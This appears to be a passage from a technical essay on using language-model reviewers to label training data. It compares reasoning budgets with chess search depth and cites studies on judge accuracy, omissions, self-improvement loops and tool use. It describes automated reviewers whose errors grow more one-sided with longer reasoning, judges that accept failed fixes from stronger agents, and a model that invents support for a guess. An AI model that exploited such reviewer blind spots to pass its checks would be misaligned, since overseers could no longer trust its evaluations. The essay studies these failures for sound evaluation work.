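With 16 candidates, the student's acceptance rate is 13 points above the reference's, which is 25 points above the true rate. Relabelling with the reference could reduce the 13-point gap but not the 25-point one. The developer should stop at four candidates, since 16 take more compute and show no further gain.

A sample used to choose between versions cannot also measure the winner fairly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the loop reused the same 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it reused 256. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain, but individual estimates were still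 off by about 6 points.

The checks must also come from outside the loop, for example from tablebases, program tests or people who have not seen the scores. A language-model judge can be more independent if it has to solve the problem before comparing its answer with the writer's. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, this cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made the smallest judge less reliable.

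Finally, the developer should decide in advance when to stop. One rule is to stop when the student's score rises but the checked results have not improved by more than chance would explain. The developer should also keep earlier versions of the writer, because Wolf and colleagues found that a writer that had already overoptimised was hard to repair with a better student, and that restarting each round from the original writer worked most reliably.

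## Whether reasoning budget works like search depth for language-model reviewers

More reasoning sometimes improves a language-model reviewer's judgements, but on some questions it makes them worse. It is therefore a less reliable way to bring labels closer to the truth than deeper search in chess, which usually leads to better moves despite exceptions such as fortresses.

### What a reviewer's budget can buy

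| Budget | What more of it adds | Nearest equivalent in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | A longer written analysis before the verdict | A deeper search |
| Effort setting | Whatever the provider attaches to names such as "low" and "high" | A program's preset playing levels |
| Repeated reviews | Fresh verdicts from the same model | Rerunning a search with another hash table size |
| Several reviewers | Verdicts from other models | Asking a different engine |
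| Tools | Results from running code, checking a proof or looking up a source | A tablebase lookup |

Developers usually control reasoning through the effort setting, which is not comparable across models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that settings with the same name rely on different mechanisms in different models. Token counts at the same setting differ even within one model family. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, review the same recordings of AI agents using computers. At the "xhigh" setting, they wrote about 7,100, 7,200 and 11,700 tokens per task, respectively. At "max", they wrote 12,000, 18,300 and 18,100.

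### Grading proofs with more reasoning

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models olympiad proofs with a correct solution and a grading rubric, then compared their pass/fail verdicts with those of human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at its default setting, using about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof. At the high setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof, cost four times as much and again agreed on 84.0%.

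Ten of Gemini's 200 verdicts changed with the extra reasoning. Agreement with the experts stayed the same, so five verdicts must have moved towards the experts and five away. With so few changes, the 95% interval for the effect of the extra reasoning runs from about -3 to +3 points. Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, so ordinary variation between runs could account for all ten changes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored between 82.9% and 87.5% in four runs at the same setting.

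Reasoning effort mattered much more for GPT-OSS-120B, whose agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest on a different sample of 200 proofs. The benchmark's totals imply that rejecting every proof in that sample would have scored 68.5%, only slightly below the model's score at minimal effort. The two results may mean that a reviewer needs enough reasoning to carry out the check and gains little from more. Gemini may already have had enough at its default setting, especially with a correct solution to compare against.

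### Where reasoning helps small judges

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Each model judged with its reasoning mode on and off. They also gave the non-reasoning judges help such as a written rubric for each type of question. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

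| Type of question | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation and the rubric about 1.3 times. The rubric worked better than reasoning on safety, probably because those verdicts depend on a policy about what a model should refuse, which longer reasoning does not reveal. Even with reasoning, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on difficult chat and safety.

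Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar division when they compared Qwen3 judges on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes did harm. In the harmful cases they read, the judges went wrong by bringing in irrelevant considerations. But reasoning can also help with softer judgements. When *STRIVE* (2026) asked judges to rate how plausible statements were, reasoning improved their agreement with people in nine of ten comparisons.

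*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) seems at first to contradict the result for mathematics. It gave 13 small judges either 10 tokens or up to 8,192 to judge whether an answer was correct. Eight of the judges were more accurate on mathematics with only 10 tokens. On general questions, reasoning improved accuracy for eight. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

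The design explains much of the difference. The judges were given the correct answer and, for quick verdicts, were prompted to look only at the final answer. For mathematics, that reduces the job to comparing two numbers. The correct verdict also depended only on the final answer, so a judge that rejected a right answer because of faulty working was counted as wrong. These results are therefore weak evidence about reviews in which the judge has to find the mistake itself.

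### When one verdict improves and another gets worse

The OSWorld-Pro test provides the most detailed evidence, because Wang and colleagues ran each judge at six effort settings and asked it several questions about the same steps. For every step of an agent's attempt at a long computer task, people had recorded which part of the task (subgoal) the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A subgoal might be infeasible because it requires a menu option that does not exist.

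The table shows the results for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common verdicts equally; a perfect score is 100.

| Effort | Tokens written per task | Completed? | Made progress? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Low | 2,706 | 86.8 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 91.3 | 68.1 | 64.1 |
| High | 4,900 | 93.3 | 69.8 | 65.8 |
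| Xhigh | 7,072 | 93.8 | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| Max | 12,004 | 94.3 | 74.7 | 61.9 |
| Human performance | | 97.6 | 94.1 | 91.6 |

With more reasoning effort, Sol became almost as good as people at recognising completed subgoals. Its verdicts on progress first got worse, then improved, and its verdicts on feasibility were worst at the highest setting. People judged 15.3% of cases infeasible, while Sol judged 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it therefore caught at most about a third of the infeasible cases.

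A developer who looked only at Sol's average over the four questions would see it rise from 74.8 to 82.0 and choose the maximum reasoning budget. A student trained on the resulting labels would learn to recognise completed work, because those labels are good, but would also learn from bad labels to call impossible subgoals feasible.

### Looking for what is missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that reasoning reduced but did not fix. Their judges compared the transcript of a medical consultation with notes written from it. Each test pair had one clean note and one with a single error. The researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

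Eight simple judges without reasoning scored 0.79 to 0.94 on errors that added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact had been left out. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission, unlike a wrong statement, gives the judge nothing to point to. They then varied the reasoning budget on 131 omissions, keeping each prompt the same.

| Prompt or method | No reasoning | High reasoning |
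|---|---|---|
| Is the note faithful and complete? | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Same question, with a list of the transcript's facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Instruction to list the facts, then check each one | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate "present or absent" verdict on every fact | 0.786 | Not tested |

The last method beat every long review without using any reasoning budget. It replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions such as "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" The fourth row also shows why developers should test prompts at the reasoning budget they will use. An automatic prompt search had produced the instruction to list and check facts, but it tested its candidates without reasoning, so the judge had no room to follow the instruction.

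The judges' advantage on added or altered content over omissions grew with more reasoning. When the deleted fact was still stated elsewhere in the note, the judges stayed close to chance at every budget. This second result is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it seems, because such a note arguably omits nothing.

Fox works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the winning method resembles the way the benchmark was built. But a separate fact-checking method with its own prompts did about equally well, so the result is less likely to depend on one prompt.

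### Answers that change from right to wrong

Studies of models answering questions offer indirect evidence of how long reasoning can affect a verdict. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two open models reason for longer on competition mathematics by adding the word "Wait" whenever they tried to stop. In one example, a model had the correct count of 220 after 4,000 tokens, but then decided that it had overcounted, and by 8,000 tokens it had changed its answer to 198.

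How often this happens is unclear. The paper lists 31 changes from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, but 61 in the narrower range from 8,000 to 16,000. Its accuracy figures suggest a plateau more than a collapse. The better model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of less than one problem out of 60.

The limit is clearer on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models that had no access to outside sources. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, reasoned at high effort, the share of questions it answered wrongly on one benchmark rose by 25 percentage points. Nearly all the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.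 In its written reasoning, a guess such as "maybe in 2005" gradually turned into "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by invented details.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, cannot be worked out from the question, further computation by the same model cannot add information about it. More reasoning might therefore help a reviewer find a gap in an argument, but it cannot establish whether an unfamiliar citation is real.

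### Several short reviews instead of one long one

A developer can spend the same money on repeated reviews. When Grayzel passed a proof only if GPT-OSS-120B passed it in all three runs, agreement with the experts was 88.8%, compared with an average of 85.1% for single runs. A majority vote of the three runs gave 84.7%, no better than one run. This model tended to pass too many proofs, and requiring unanimity removed some of the accidental passes. The same rule would be wrong for a model that is already too strict.

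Voting helps less when the reviewers make the same mistakes. In Laddha and colleagues' test, the best jury of three different judges scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Judges that debated were less accurate than the strongest participant alone. For the medical notes, combining eight reviews raised the score on omissions only from 0.585 to 0.634 at best. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a related problem. After a model clarified the judging instructions without seeing human labels, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

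The evidence on splitting a budget is thin. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 reasoning tokens for each of 30 competition problems. One long attempt solved 67%, a vote among three attempts of 8,000 tokens solved 63%, and three attempts of 6,000 tokens followed by a summary solved 80%. The summary method's lead over the single attempt was four problems, and it disappeared with a different model. The study also tested how well models solve problems, rather than how well they review solutions.

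### Exact moves and unchecked claims

A chess engine can misjudge who is winning, but its search contains only positions the rules allow, and the score is certain when a line reaches checkmate. A language-model reviewer reasons from intermediate claims it writes itself, such as "this function returns a sorted list" or "the second lemma covers the case n = 0", and these claims can be false.

If each claim in a review has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a review with 40 claims is free of errors 67% of the time and one with 200 claims 13% of the time. A long review can still reach the right verdict, because many errors will not affect it and the review may catch its own mistakes. But a search can examine a million positions without making an illegal move, while a language-model reviewer has no similar safeguard against errors in its reasoning.

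The type of question also matters, because considering more possibilities can give a reviewer more chances to make a particular error, much as picking the best of several noisy scores inflates a search's evaluation. Suppose a reviewer rejects a proof if any objection seems serious, and each objection to a correct proof has a 2% chance of seeming serious. The reviewer will wrongly reject 10% of correct proofs after considering five objections and 45% after considering 30. If it is instead asked whether a task is feasible, it may accept as soon as any route looks workable. If each route to an impossible goal has a 10% chance of looking workable, the reviewer will wrongly answer "feasible" 27% of the time after considering three routes and 79% of the time after considering 15.

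This may be why Sol called fewer subgoals infeasible as it reasoned for longer, although Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation. It would also fit a result from Laddha and colleagues, who found that telling Phi-4-mini, a small judge, to be strict lowered its accuracy by about 1 point with 10-token verdicts and by 12 points with long reasoning. But long reasoning does not always make judges easier to sway. Two of the five judges in that study varied less between such instructions when they reasoned. Jayarao and colleagues also found that reasoning made the judge more consistent when they swapped the order of the answers or padded the worse one with extra words.

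### Scale, truth and bias

Search depth is also an imperfect scale because engines skip many moves. But if the engine version and settings are fixed, depth 20 follows depth 19 in a known way, and a developer can repeat the search years later. With reasoning budgets, a provider can change what a setting such as "high" means, and some models adjust their reasoning length automatically. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Grayzel's comparison, does not accept a reasoning budget.

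The truth is also less settled than in chess. Some reviews have definite answers, such as whether a program crashes on a given input, but others depend on a standard that people apply differently. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 proofs on which the judges and the human expert disagreed, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision often depended on convention, such as whether a solution may cite a well-known theorem without proving it.

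Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives an example in which the ranking of two agents depended on the standard used. On a customer-service benchmark, one agent scored nine points higher than the other by the official measure, but one judge ranked them the other way because it penalised a procedural habit that the official measure does not count. More reasoning cannot settle which of the two standards a developer wants.

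A reviewer's bias can persist with a larger reasoning budget, just as a chess engine can keep misjudging fortresses when it searches deeper. A reviewer that favours confident writing can spend its extra tokens finding reasons for that preference. But a search can sometimes reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, and a reviewer working only from its own text has no equivalent endpoint.

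### Reviews that reach a final result

The comparison with search is most convincing when the reviewer has tools. If a booking program fails on 1% of possible inputs, a reviewer that only reads the code may miss the fault however large its budget. A reviewer that runs the code on random inputs has a 63% chance of seeing it fail with 100 inputs and a 99% chance with 500. A wrong output is as conclusive as a checkmate. Lean's proof checker is similarly conclusive because it accepts only valid steps.

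When a reviewer can run tests or check proofs, more budget works much as depth does in the endgame, because more cases reach a definite result. It also has a similar weakness. If booking software fails only on bookings that cross midnight, and the reviewer never tests one, more tests of the same kind won't find the fault. A Lean proof can also be valid but prove a different statement from the one the author intended.

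*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small judges to write and run code while comparing answers. They did better than text-only judges trained on the same data, most clearly on mathematics and on whether an answer followed its instructions. One judge with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1 on mathematics, compared with 74.9 for the much larger Claude Opus 4, but only 64.8 on factual accuracy, compared with 82.7 for Claude Opus 4. Code can check a calculation or count the words in an answer, but it cannot check most facts.

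A reviewer needs to look things up to check facts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found that running code and searching for information were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges it classified. Search avoids the limit that Zhao and colleagues described because it brings in information the model did not have. A source can be wrong, though, so a search result is less conclusive than a program's output.

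Tools may matter more as the work under review improves. On SWE-bench, where agents try to fix real software faults, Li compared judges' verdicts with the results of running the tests. The more capable the agent, the more often judges accepted its failed fixes. Running the tests exposed these failures. Longer reviews might also have caught some of them, but Li did not vary the judges' reasoning budgets.

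### Longer reviews that repeat the same bias

The strongest argument against treating reasoning budget like search depth is that extra reasoning can remove the errors that matter least for training and leave the ones that matter most. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) compared one evaluator with human labels at three effort settings. From low to high effort, its average agreement rose from 97.9% to 99.1%, and it became clearly better at identifying failures. Yet its errors became more one-sided, with the largest gap between its failure rates and the human ones growing from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

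Those gaps are small, but they show how a better reference can fail to produce a better student. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in training, so removing them helps little. If the reviewer also becomes more consistently wrong about one kind of case, as Sol did about feasibility, the student learns that mistake more readily.

Chess engines have the same problem with fortresses, and developers still train on their scores, but those developers have evidence from tablebases and millions of game results that deeper search generally improves play. Developers of language-model reviewers have to measure whether longer reasoning helps or hurts for each task, and sometimes for each question within a task.

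### Deciding whether the long review should supply the labels

The following procedure uses a few hundred cases. In its invented example, a developer wants proposed changes to a program labeled as acceptable or unacceptable.

1. **Check that the verdict has a definite meaning.** Two experts judge the same 50 or 100 cases separately. If they often disagree, the developer should write a clearer rubric before paying for more reasoning. In OSWorld-Pro, people agreed almost perfectly on which subgoal a step targeted and less well on whether it was feasible.

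2. **Change only the budget.** The developer runs the two-budget test, including the repeat runs, with the same model version, prompt and tools, and records the tokens actually used.

3. **Have experts settle the changed verdicts**, without telling them which review was longer. If g verdicts changed from wrong to right and h from right to wrong among n cases, the gain in accuracy is (g − h)/n, with a standard error of about √(g + h − (g − h)²/n)/n.

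| Kind of change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains or may contain a logic error | 300 | 36 | 8 | +9.3 ± 4.2 points |
| May leave out a requirement | 200 | 6 | 10 | −2.0 ± 3.9 points |
| All | 500 | 42 | 18 | +4.8 ± 3.0 points |

The long review is better overall, but only because it does better on logic errors. There is no sign that it helps with missing requirements. The developer should sort the cases into kinds before seeing the results, since anyone who looks through enough categories will find one where the long review looks bad.

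4. **Check some unchanged verdicts too.** As with two engine searches, both reviews may share an error. The developer should also compare how often each review says "acceptable" with how often the experts do. A share that moves away from the experts' share as the budget grows is a warning of the kind that Sol's feasibility verdicts gave.

5. **Spend the same money on something else.** For missing requirements, the developer could list the requirements and ask for a separate verdict on each. For logic errors, the reviewer could run tests. A rubric or several short reviews may also match the long review for less.

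6. **Compare students, not just references.** Suppose the short review is right 80% of the time and the long one 84.8%, and the long one costs four times as much. If the errors are random, the earlier formula for noisy labels makes one long-review label worth about 1.3 short-review labels, so the developer should buy the short ones, unless the long review corrects systematic errors or cases are scarce. Training one small student on each set of labels, at equal total cost, and testing both on expert verdicts can show which situation applies.

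The cost of a review should include everything the reviewer reads. In Wang and colleagues' test, most of the cost came from the recordings, so going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised Sol's cost by only about a third, from $189 to $250, while the cost of Gemini's proof grading quadrupled.

| Result that counts against the long review | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Changes to wrong are as common as changes to right | The short review |
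| It helps with some kinds of case and harms others | The long review only where it helps |
| Its share of one verdict moves away from the experts' share | A different question or rubric |
| Experts find the same errors in verdicts that did not change | Tools, separate checks or human labels |
| Checks of individual facts or requirements do better | Those checks as the reference |
| The student trained on short reviews does equally well | More short reviews |
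| Its advantage disappears on work from a newer system | A new test before labelling that work |
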